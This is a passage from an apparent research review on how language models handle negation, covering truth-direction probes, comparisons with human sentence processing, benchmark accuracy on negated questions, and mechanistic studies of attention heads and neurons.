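| Inversion | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Chance | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | −5 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

All three probes separate the affirmative sentences perfectly and differ only on the negated ones. With real activations, scatter moves the AUROC closer to 0.5, especially when the gap is small compared with the scatter.

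The vector b can cause a different error. Suppose that in the success case it adds 2 to every affirmative score and subtracts 2 from every negated one. The affirmative sentences now score 7 and −3, so a researcher would put the cut-off between true and false at the midpoint, 2. The negated sentences score 1 and −5, which are both below the cut-off. The probe therefore classifies every negated sentence as false, which lowers its accuracy, but its AUROC is still 1 because it ranks the true ones above the false ones.

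We can check the derivation against the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B that Vicidomini (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. The cosine between the true-minus-false differences for affirmative and negated sentences was −0.415. By the formula above, the cosine is negative exactly when t_P is longer than t_G. (If the two differences were equally long, t_P would be about 1.6 times as long as t_G.) A direction fitted to affirmative sentences should therefore invert on negated ones. It did so on facts outside the training data, with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

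Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences avoids the problem, because t_P then cancels out of the averages and the probe points along t_G. In *Social Priors*, a t_G fitted to the larger model Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could still fail on that model, because a model can contain a usable t_G and a longer t_P at the same layer, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did.

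The formula is exact for mean-difference probes but only a guide for logistic regression, the usual way to train the weights. Logistic regression also depends on the scatter and tends to give less weight to noisy directions. In the idealised case where the scatter is normally distributed and the same for true and false sentences, the formula still holds if we measure each vector's length relative to the scatter along it. In the inversion case, if the standard deviation is 1 along t_G and 4 along t_P, the comparison is between 1² and (2/4)². The t_G term is larger, so the logistic probe succeeds where the mean-difference probe inverts. Real data depart from this ideal, and the training settings also affect the weights.

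### The core-match direction does not detect "not"

The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, shows whether a sentence's core claim holds, not whether the sentence contains "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore get the same contribution from it. It is called polarity-sensitive because a high value goes with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. The name is easy to misunderstand. Vicidomini shortens it to "polarity direction", and Poulis and colleagues conclude from a strong t_P in the early layers that probes there mainly capture sentence polarity.

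An inverted probe, whose AUROC on negated sentences is near 0, can't be a polarity detector. A probe that detected only "not" would give all negated sentences about the same score, so its AUROC among them would be near 0.5. The inverted probe also couldn't have learned to detect polarity, because its training sentences were all affirmative.

In the equation, the vector b shows whether "not" is present. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal at the last token of the negated phrase, for example at "amphibian" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. A model can therefore encode the "not" early and still have a t_P longer than its t_G.

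### Four predictions

With these terms we can state what each human finding predicts, and what result would count against it.

| Finding in people | Prediction for a model | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People represent the core claim and then revise it (two-step account). | t_P is longer than t_G in early layers and shorter in later ones, so the probe first inverts and then works. | t_G is longer at every layer that separates true from false affirmatives, or it never becomes longer. |
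| Readers use the "not" directly when context supports the denial (one-step account). | In such contexts, affirmative and negated sentences share a truth direction from the first layer that has one. | Early inversion is just as strong with a supporting context as without one. |
| "Not good" is milder than "bad" (weakening). | The gap between true and false is smaller among negated sentences than among affirmative ones. | The gaps are equally large. |
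| People can store "not guilty" as "innocent", but "not romantic" has no such replacement (ready opposites). | Probes do better on negated words that have a familiar opposite. | Opposites make no difference among words that are equally common and familiar to the model. |

A change from t_P to t_G across layers would fit the two-step account but would not establish it, because the model might compute the two in parallel and take longer to compute truth. In a two-step process, the later layers use the earlier result, so removing t_P from the early layers should damage t_G in the later ones.

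Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, used a similar intervention on a related task. They gave two models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to classify the claim as necessarily true, necessarily false or impossible to determine. The paper proposed that models check whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether they have the same polarity. If the events match, the claim is true when the polarities match and false when they differ. If the events differ, the answer is "cannot be determined" regardless of polarity. This is close to Clark and Chase's procedure, with a second sentence in place of the picture.

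To test the proposal, Doan and colleagues searched for the part of an activation that carried each variable, then swapped only that part between prompts. Swapping the part for the claim's polarity produced the predicted answer in at least 88% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Phi-4 Mini Instruct in every control condition. These models can evidently keep polarity separate from content, as a two-step process requires. The result doesn't show that they process content before polarity. The experiment also had the models compare two sentences, which is a different task from judging one sentence against stored knowledge.

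To test the one-step prediction, a researcher could put a sentence such as "Some people think that Paris is in Australia" before the denial. All four cells need the same kind of introduction, because if a phrase such as "contrary to popular belief" came only before true denials, a probe could learn the phrase and appear to handle the "not" correctly.

Weakening is harder to translate into a prediction, because Zuanazzi and colleagues' two measures imply different signs. Suppose "not" multiplies the model's signal for a word by a number k. If k is 1, "not" has no effect, and if k is −1, it reverses the meaning completely. The brain recordings resemble a k between 0 and 1, because the pattern for "not bad" was a weaker version of the pattern for "bad". A probe trained on affirmative sentences would then show a small gap with the wrong sign. People's final ratings resemble a k between −1 and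 0, which would give a small gap with the right sign. If k is 0.5 or −0.5, for example, the gap is half as large as for affirmative sentences, with opposite signs in the two cases.

AUROC is a poor measure for this prediction because it ignores the size of the gap. Converting it to another scale doesn't help. Laubrock reports sensitivity (d′), which expresses the separation in units of scatter, but with 748 pairs his values can't exceed 4.54, the value for an AUROC of 1. Researchers would need to compare the gap itself with the scatter along the same direction.

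Test sentences for words with ready opposites need a context that settles whether they are true, as in "Tom leaves his clothes on the floor. Tom is not tidy." Zhou and colleagues found signs that models replace negated phrases with affirmative ideas. In the middle layers, "not" with "gas" raised the score of "solid", which resembles replacing "not guilty" with "innocent". But "not in Asia" also raised the score of "America", which isn't the opposite of Asia. If a model can find a replacement without a true opposite, ready opposites should help it less than they help people.

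### Are layers like reading time?

Under the two-step prediction, early layers correspond to the first few hundred milliseconds after a person reads a word. Some evidence for this comes from ordinary reading. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) decoded ten models' predictions for each word after every layer to measure how deep in the network each prediction formed, then compared the results with eight sets of English reading data. People spent longer on words that the models resolved in later layers than on equally surprising words resolved earlier.

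The effect was small, though. Adding depth improved predictions of reading times about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word. When Riccio and Maturo treated the datasets as a sample of possible datasets, they could not distinguish the average improvement from zero. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) gives broader support. Across 20 models and six kinds of task, measures of how the computation developed over the layers improved predictions of human processing over those from the final layer alone. Larger models did not always resemble people more.

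Even the order in which human reading measures match a model's layers is uncertain. Riccio and Maturo describe work by Kuribayashi and colleagues in which quick measures of reading matched earlier layers, and a later study by the same group in which this order reversed at syntactically difficult points. Negated sentences are also difficult, so they may not follow the usual order.

Even if human and model measurements correlate, people and models still process sentences differently. A person can spend an extra half-second on a hard sentence, but a model with 32 layers uses all 32 on every token. The closest equivalent to a slow response is a truth value that can be read only from a late layer. When psychologists delay the picture after a sentence, they give the reader more time with no new words. In a model, the equivalent of that delay can be either a deeper layer at the same token or a later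 position in the text.

Readers also take in the words one at a time. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) contrasts recurrent networks with Transformers, the design of today's main language models. A recurrent network carries what it has read forward in a state of limited size, so earlier words tend to fade. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. A Transformer processing the full stop in "Paris is not in Australia." can therefore draw on "Paris", "not" and "Australia" from the first layer on. If its early layers track only the core claim, they do so even though "not" was available to them.

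The model could still do the computation in at least two ways. It could match Paris with Australia, find that they don't fit, and then apply the "not". Or it could combine "not" with "Australia" into something like "elsewhere" and match Paris with that, in which case it might never represent the core claim that Paris is in Australia. Only the first way produces the two-step pattern. Even that pattern would not be a sign of human-like reading, because a layered network has to do things in some order.

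Models also differ from human readers in that a prompt can contain the task. Psychologists have argued over whether verification experiments measure understanding or only the decision that follows, and a similar problem arises with models. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those they found without a question. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals. A probe may therefore find something different at the end of a statement than at the point where the model prepares its answer, and comparisons with human reading should use the end of the statement.

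If writers, like speakers, mostly deny what somebody might believe, then a language model's training text contains many sentences like "scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" and very few like "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Test sets built from templates would then consist mainly of the odd denials that people also find hard. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show how a truth direction can form because true statements tend to occur near other true statements. By the same logic, a model should be more likely to use one direction for both denials and affirmative statements if true ones of each kind appear together in its training text. The toy model doesn't settle whether this happens, which would depend on how many denials the text contains and what surrounds them.

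Finally, there is no single human process to compare a model with. Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. They cite Nieuwland and Kuperberg's scuba experiment, among other studies, but that experiment is better evidence that people don't need this first step. Zhou and colleagues cite other brain research for the view that people construct a negated meaning directly. Whether a model counts as human-like could therefore depend on which account of human processing is used.

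### What carries over to models

The two-step prediction can still be made for a language model as a claim about the order of computation across layers, without converting layers into milliseconds. Testing it requires sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because an early t_P might otherwise reflect only word association, as the N400 in the sparrow experiment might. The prediction about context can also still be made, and the training text makes it more plausible. But confirming it would not show that a model works out why a writer is denying something, because the model could have learned which words tend to surround a true denial.

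The weakening effect of negation seen in people carries over only to words that allow degrees, such as "good". A smaller gap for sentences about cities and countries would need another explanation, such as poor handling of "not".

The prediction about opposites has two parts, one about representation and one about memory. A model may well represent "not guilty" more accurately than "not romantic", for the same reason people do. People also forget the "not" over time, but a model has no comparable loss within a single prompt because it can still draw on the original tokens. A closer parallel to human memory for a denial is what a model retains after training on it, when the text is no longer available.

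## How well do language models answer when a sentence is negated?

The simplest way to test a language model on negation is to ask it questions and score the answers, without looking at its activations. In the first such tests, in 2019, BERT and similar models often answered as if the "not" were absent. The strongest models of 2026 can follow exact rules about "not" without error, but they still get some short negated questions wrong. These errors have several causes, and some apparent errors come from the wording of the test.

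### The first tests

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested two sizes of BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word, on 72 of the sparrow-type sentences that Fischler and colleagues had shown to human readers. Both versions gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence, such as "bird" over "tree" after "A robin is a". They still gave "bird" the higher probability after "A robin is not a", and the false ending was more probable than the true one in every negated sentence.

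Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a similar test with 42,867 negated sentences. The larger BERT model completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". On the largest group of facts, its top guess was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time. For a version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%.

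They also tested whether BERT could learn negation by training a new copy on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. If the training text said that something was good, the model should have worked out that it was not bad. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. BERT's design therefore allowed it to learn this simple kind of negation, but training it to fill in missing words had not been enough.

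BERT was also an extreme case. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 models on Ettinger's sentences, and only BERT and a smaller model trained to imitate it scored zero on the simple negated ones. The set is small, so differences among the other models mean little.

### Different failures, similar scores

A model can answer a negated sentence as if "not" were absent. It can also treat "not" as a surface cue, for example by calling every negated sentence false, or process "not" correctly but fail to draw the right inference from the sentence. Some models tend to give the same answer whatever the question, which can produce errors that look like any of these failures.

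In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) built a test that separates most of these patterns. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and about two-thirds of the sentences contain a negation. They made false claims by replacing a word with a random one. For example, "Bills are commonly part of birds" is true, and "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" is false. Replacing "commonly" with "never" reverses the truth values, so the test includes true and false sentences both with and without negation. The models had to answer "True" or "False".

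The first three rows below show the percentage of correct answers that each pattern would produce, and the others show results for three models. (About 5% of the sentences, those about opposites, don't fit the column headings.)

| | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls every negated sentence false | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
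| Calls everything true | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA-65B (base model) | 96 | 1 | 99 | 3 |
| Flan-T5-xxl (instruction-tuned) | 86 | 95 | 6 | 96 |
| Vicuna-13B (chat model) | 83 | 78 | 3 | 85 |

LLaMA-65B labeled almost every sentence true, so its 99% accuracy on true negated sentences is not evidence that it handled negation correctly. Flan-T5 and Vicuna classified affirmative sentences well but labeled nearly every negated sentence false. If the test had contained only true affirmative and false negated sentences, both models would have appeared to handle negation well.

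The results on sentences about opposites confirm that these two models were reacting to a cue. Flan-T5 was right on only 22% of true negated sentences such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context." It was right on 98% when the two words were synonyms, which makes the negated sentence false.

García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna further on affirmative sentences alone. It then scored 96% on affirmative sentences and 6–7% on negated ones, a clear case of ignoring "not". The model's answers to negated sentences were inverted, as a probe's outputs can be when it is trained only on affirmative sentences.

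The answers alone don't show where in the model an error arises. Zhou and colleagues found that open models often answer negated questions wrongly even though some of their internal components process the negation correctly.

### Size and instruction tuning

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested whether larger models handle negation better. In one task, models completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". The researchers measured how much of the probability in each model's top guesses went to words that make the sentence false, such as "painkiller". In the GPT-Neo family, this error grew with size, and the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, did best. The error was 0.083 for a 6-billion-parameter model, 0.172 for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Truong and colleagues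 link this trend to evidence that larger models memorise more of their training text.

Instruction tuning helped much more when the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of negated sentence pairs with three possible answers, GPT-3 scored 27%, below chance, and InstructGPT scored 64%. Telling InstructGPT that the question required reasoning about negation raised its score to 67%. OpenAI had not published the tuning data, which may have included similar questions.

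Negation made one kind of inference harder. A man who owns a dog owns a mammal, but a man who does not own a dog may still own another mammal, because negation reverses the direction of the inference. On questions of this kind, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-3 scored 54% and InstructGPT scored 47%, or 40% with the extra instruction. ChatGPT made the same mistake in an example from Truong and colleagues, concluding from "not own a dog" that the man owned no mammal. This is a failure to draw the inference, but a model that overlooked the "not" in both sentences would give the same answer, so the score alone doesn't prove that the model processed the "not".

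Models trained on negated sentences can score highly, but they may not do as well on forms of negation missing from their training. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna on their whole dataset, and it scored 96% on new sentences. When they trained it on affirmative sentences and only those negations that cover a whole clause, it scored 96% on new negations of that type but 35% on sentences such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

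### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Current models also give different answers when the form of a negation changes. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short questions about what is certain, probable or possible. In one, they stated that Savir must be at a party and asked whether it was true that Savir would probably be there, which it is. Other questions contained invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably". They turned off written reasoning where possible, so that the scores would reflect immediate answers.

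They then negated the questions in two ways, with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that", "Is it invalid to conclude that") or with the separate word "not" ("Is it not correct that", "Is it not valid to conclude that"). Their answer key gives both forms of a question the same answer. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The gap was far larger for some of the strongest models.

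| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" is ambiguous, because English speakers often use such questions to invite agreement. Someone who answers "yes" to "Is it not correct that Paris is in France?" usually means that Paris is in France. Scoring the questions on that reading reverses every correct answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gets 82.5% right and Claude Opus 4.7 gets 79.2%, about the same as with the prefix. Both models seem to have read the questions this way, which is not what the researchers intended.

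Ambiguity doesn't fully explain these results. "Is it not probable that…?" can also be read as inviting agreement, but average accuracy on it was 56.5%, similar to the prefix questions, while accuracy on "Does it not follow that…?" was 29.2%. The models therefore don't interpret negated questions consistently. Accuracy also fell when the negation was unambiguous, from 71.0% with "Is it true that" to 58.4% with "Is it false that".

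Many models did badly even without negation because they favoured one answer, whether "yes" or "no". Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer is "no". Only nine models beat the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the negated questions, only ten did.

Larger models were usually less biased toward one answer, although in the DeepSeek-R1 family the two larger models were more biased than the smallest. Accuracy rose from 55% to 72% between the smallest and largest Qwen 3 models, and from 59% to 82% in the Gemma 4 family, though it did not rise steadily with size. Larger models were only slightly better on "Does it not follow that…?", as we would expect if they, like smaller models, interpret the question as an invitation to agree.

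### Judging what someone should not do

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

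Four small open models agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so they mostly disagreed with both. Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the action if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not", which made the endorsement rate rise from 24% to 77% when the proposal was negated. The models may have ignored the "not", or they may tend to disagree with whatever they are asked. Consistent answers would give agreement rates that total 100%. American commercial models came closer to this, agreeing with 25% of the "should" proposals and 66% of the "should not" proposals.

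The yes-or-no format also exaggerated the change. Two people read 198 of the responses and their explanations. Of the 102 responses counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not really endorse it, and in 25 of those the explanation gave reasons against it. When the sample was weighted to represent all the responses, real endorsement was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", so the apparent rise disappeared.

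The models in these experiments judged proposals about other people's behaviour, although the experiments are sometimes described as tests of whether models obey prohibitions. Elkins and Chun say that their results don't show whether a model would follow an instruction such as "do not delete the file".

### Written reasoning and the strongest models

In most of Elkins and Chun's tests, the model had to give its decision before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve the decision. They also compared two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, one of which reasons before it answers. The largest difference in endorsement between any two of four wordings fell from 47 percentage points without reasoning to 20 with it. Two of the wordings changed more than the "not", so we can't attribute all of the improvement to better handling of negation. On the two wordings that differed only by "not", the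 reasoning version was almost perfectly consistent, with rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" that added up to within about one percentage point of 100%.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, set a much harder reasoning task. They gave models a set of rules and told them exactly how to interpret "not". Suppose that e is true if f is not, and f is true if e is not. There are two consistent possibilities, one with e true and one with f true. Whether e counts as true depends on the interpretation:

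- If e has to be true in at least one consistent possibility, the answer is yes.
- If e has to be true in all of them, the answer is no.
- If the interpretation allows a third value, e is undefined.
- If "not f" means that a search for a proof of f has failed, the search goes back and forth between the two rules and never ends.

The test used 120 sets of rules, many with longer chains, and software computed the right answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four interpretations. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 94.8%. In most of its errors, it correctly labelled a loop as undefined but then treated it as false in the next step, which is a failure of inference. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation. They were older and smaller than the best models, so this isn't a fair comparison of open and closed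 models in general.

The best models can therefore reason correctly from "not" when the rules are explicit, but they may still get simpler questions wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was also included in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, where it repeated its original answer to about 40% of negated questions.

### Are the test sentences too odd?

Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" or write "A robin is not a tree". People also find such denials harder when the context gives no reason for them. A model's errors might therefore come more from how strange the sentences are than from a problem with negation.

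This objection is strongest for tests in which the model continues a sentence. A model trained to predict text should give "tree" a low probability after "A robin is not a", because writers hardly ever deny that a robin is a tree. In an example from Kassner and Schütze, BERT's top guesses for "The capital of X is not" included "listed" and "known", which are more natural continuations than the name of a wrong city. A test that only compares the probabilities of two city names would miss these guesses.

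Ettinger tested the objection with 16 items from Nieuwland and Kuperberg's study of natural and odd negated sentences. The larger BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the natural ones, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and in none of the odd ones. The set is very small, however. Ettinger thinks BERT's training data probably just contained more statements like the natural ones, and BERT's other predictions support this explanation. For the sentence about smokers, both "easy" and "difficult" were among its top five, with or without the "not".

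Truong and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Gubelmann and Handschuh, who used closely matched sentence pairs and concluded that earlier tests had underestimated models. Gubelmann and Handschuh thought the models were sensitive to negation and that their difficulties came more from the surrounding context in the tests.

The objection is weaker when a model has to classify a complete sentence as true or false. García-Ferrero and colleagues asked two native English speakers to check 220 of their sentences. One thought 20% were plausible things to say and the other 46%, but their true-or-false judgements matched the intended answers 91% and 89% of the time. People evidently understood the odd sentences well enough to judge them, so oddness doesn't excuse a model that labels nearly every negated sentence false. It could still explain part of the difficulty, because such sentences are rare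 in training data.

The 2026 benchmarks don't compare natural and odd denials of the same facts, so they can't show how much oddness contributes to the errors of current models.

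## What does a language model compute when it reads "not"?

A language model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog" in at least two ways. It could raise the scores of animals in general and then lower the scores of frogs, toads and newts, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that, together with "animal", raises the scores of mammals and birds, which they call construction. Adding up the separate effects of each word would not produce "dog", because "not" doesn't raise the score of any particular animal and "amphibian" raises the score of "frog".

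Telling the two apart requires looking inside a layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every available token a weight, called attention, that determines how much it copies from that token. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of thousands of units called neurons that work on one token at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the activation, so researchers can remove or replace one output and see how the answer changes. They can also use the logit lens, which converts an output into scores for words with the same step that the model applies after its last layer.

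### Better odds, wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained "not" and the other had "indeed" in its place, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Each pair came with two answers, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. A model was right if it gave the correct answer a higher score than the other. Zhou and colleagues tested six open base models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

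| Model | Right on affirmative prompts | Right on negated prompts | Odds moved the right way | Right on negated prompts with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

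The fourth column compares the odds of the two answers across a pair. Suppose "frog" is 100 times as likely as "dog" after the affirmative prompt and three times as likely after the negated one. The model still gets the negated prompt wrong, but "not" has moved the odds towards "dog". The odds moved towards the correct answer in over 95% of pairs in every model. This measure is lenient because it counts any shift in that direction, however small, so a high score doesn't show that "not" has enough effect to make the model answer correctly.

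The accuracy was low partly because "dog" was the only answer counted as right. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts was 53–64%, still far below the 89–97% on affirmative ones.

An accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models were guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved during pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then rose and levelled off. Guessing would not produce such a fall, so the model probably learned a bias towards the associated word and later overcame part of it.

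### Attention heads that favour "frog"

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers were responsible. At the last token of the prompt, they let each of these heads attend only to that token and the first one, a start marker with no content. Heads already give these two tokens 64–80% of their attention on average, so this restriction should disturb the model less than deleting the heads would.

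They applied the restriction from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points (last column of the table). The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network, and accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to its final value at that layer. Zhou and colleagues call the responsible heads "shortcut heads" because they raise the score of the associated answer even when the prompt negates it.

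The gains are probably somewhat overestimated, since each is the best result from trying every starting layer on the same prompts. Even with these gains, accuracy on negated prompts stayed well below accuracy on affirmative ones, so shortcut heads explain only some of the errors.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the helpful and harmful attention heads are in nearby layers. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when attention was restricted around layer 14 of 32, but rose when it was restricted around layer 17. Restricting attention in much later layers made little difference.

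### Evidence for construction

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention heads first copy information about "not" to the end of the negated phrase, for example to "amphibian". Heads in the middle layers then carry information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Using the logit lens, Zhou and colleagues found that these middle-layer heads raised the score of "inland" when the phrase was "not located near the ocean", as construction predicts. The heads also lowered the scores of words such as "Europeans" when the negated word was "Europe", as suppression predicts.

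Later MLPs turn this information into specific answers. After the prompt "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", one component of an MLP's output raised the model's scores for "Windows" and ".exe". Zhou and colleagues found interpretable components of this kind for 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected by hand.

To compare the two mechanisms, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to examine the ten words that attention raised most in each layer from 10 to 18. For over 80% of the prompts, they found a word related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "inland", in at least one layer. Among the words that attention lowered most, they found one related to the negated word itself for just over 30% of the prompts. They conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction plays the larger part.

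This comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look, so there is better evidence that models construct something than that construction dominates. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia", so a search for signs of construction has more chances to succeed. The labelling instructions even accepted "Remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable". The percentages also measure how often a sign appears, which may differ from how much each mechanism contributes to the answer.

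Construction matters for truth probes because a model that turns "not in Australia" into "elsewhere" may never represent the core claim. Zhou and colleagues used prompts for the model to continue, which are neither true nor false, so their results don't show whether models also do this when they read a complete statement.

### Repeating "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer. They took questions from six benchmarks: two about facts, two that require reasoning over supplied text and two about images. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. After removing flawed questions, many because "never" added a meaning about time, they had 105,048 pairs.

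They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the negation, and checked whether it gave the same answer when the negation was added. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human graders on 96% of the sampled judgements.

| Model | Repeated the original answer | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
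| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |

The last column shows how often a changed answer was of the type the question asked for, such as a city. Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), so its result is weak evidence about OpenAI's strongest systems. Rates also varied widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer to 26% of the questions in one image benchmark and 65% in one reasoning benchmark.

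The open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when their confidence in it had been higher. This is surprising if a model uses stored facts to decide which answers to avoid, because higher confidence in "Madrid" should then make "Madrid" easier to rule out.

Models also reused certain substitute answers across many negated questions of the same type. When the original answer was one of these common substitutes, models repeated it more often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Repeated answers were counted when identifying the common substitutes, so the definition may account for part of this pattern.

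### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues traced the computation in four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using questions where the model had successfully changed its answer. They swapped parts of the activations between the versions of a question with and without "not", then measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the new and old answers, here "Paris" and "Madrid". On their scale, 0% means the swap had no effect and 100% means it returned the gap to its value without "not".

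Most of the effect of "not" reached the end of the question indirectly. In layers 8–11, attention copied information from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Swapping this information moved the gap by 15%. In layers 22–25, attention carried information from those words to the last token, with an effect of 22%. The direct path from "not" to the last token had an effect of only 1%.

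At the last token, "not" changed the activation in nearly the same direction for all kinds of questions. The average cosine between each change and the mean change was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical directions. Yoon and colleagues call the mean change the negation signal. Because the change is so similar across questions with different answers, the signal can't specify a particular answer such as "Paris". Subtracting it brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases in Gemma 3 12B. The effect was weaker in other models. In the main comparison, subtraction raised the rate from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B and left it at 20% in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, although subtracting at an earlier layer shifted Llama's preferences.

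Later layers respond to this signal. Some attention heads copy less from "Spain", which weakens retrieval of "Madrid". Others copy more from "the capital of", which supports cities in general. Certain MLP neurons favour particular cities, which tend to be the same whatever the original answer was.

Yoon and colleagues tested these parts by resetting them to their values without "not". Resetting five heads moved the gap by 21%, resetting 256 neurons moved it by 25%, and resetting both moved it by 35%. Resetting random sets of the same size moved it by about 2% or less. The roles of the heads and neurons overlap, because the neurons that favour substitutes also do much of the suppressing of the original answer. When the researchers doubled these neurons' response to "not", the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the substitute fell by 1.1.

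### Why the original answer survives, and a training fix

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were smaller. One retrieval head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases and from 38% to 17% in failures.

Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the changes in 606 failures. When they removed everything that five retrieval heads copied from words like "Spain", the model still repeated its answer 95% of the time. It did so 59% of the time when they doubled the neurons' response, and 58% when they did both. The neurons therefore seem to matter more than the weakened retrieval. Stronger retrieval also can't yet explain why confident answers persist, because these heads didn't support the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes in any of the four models.

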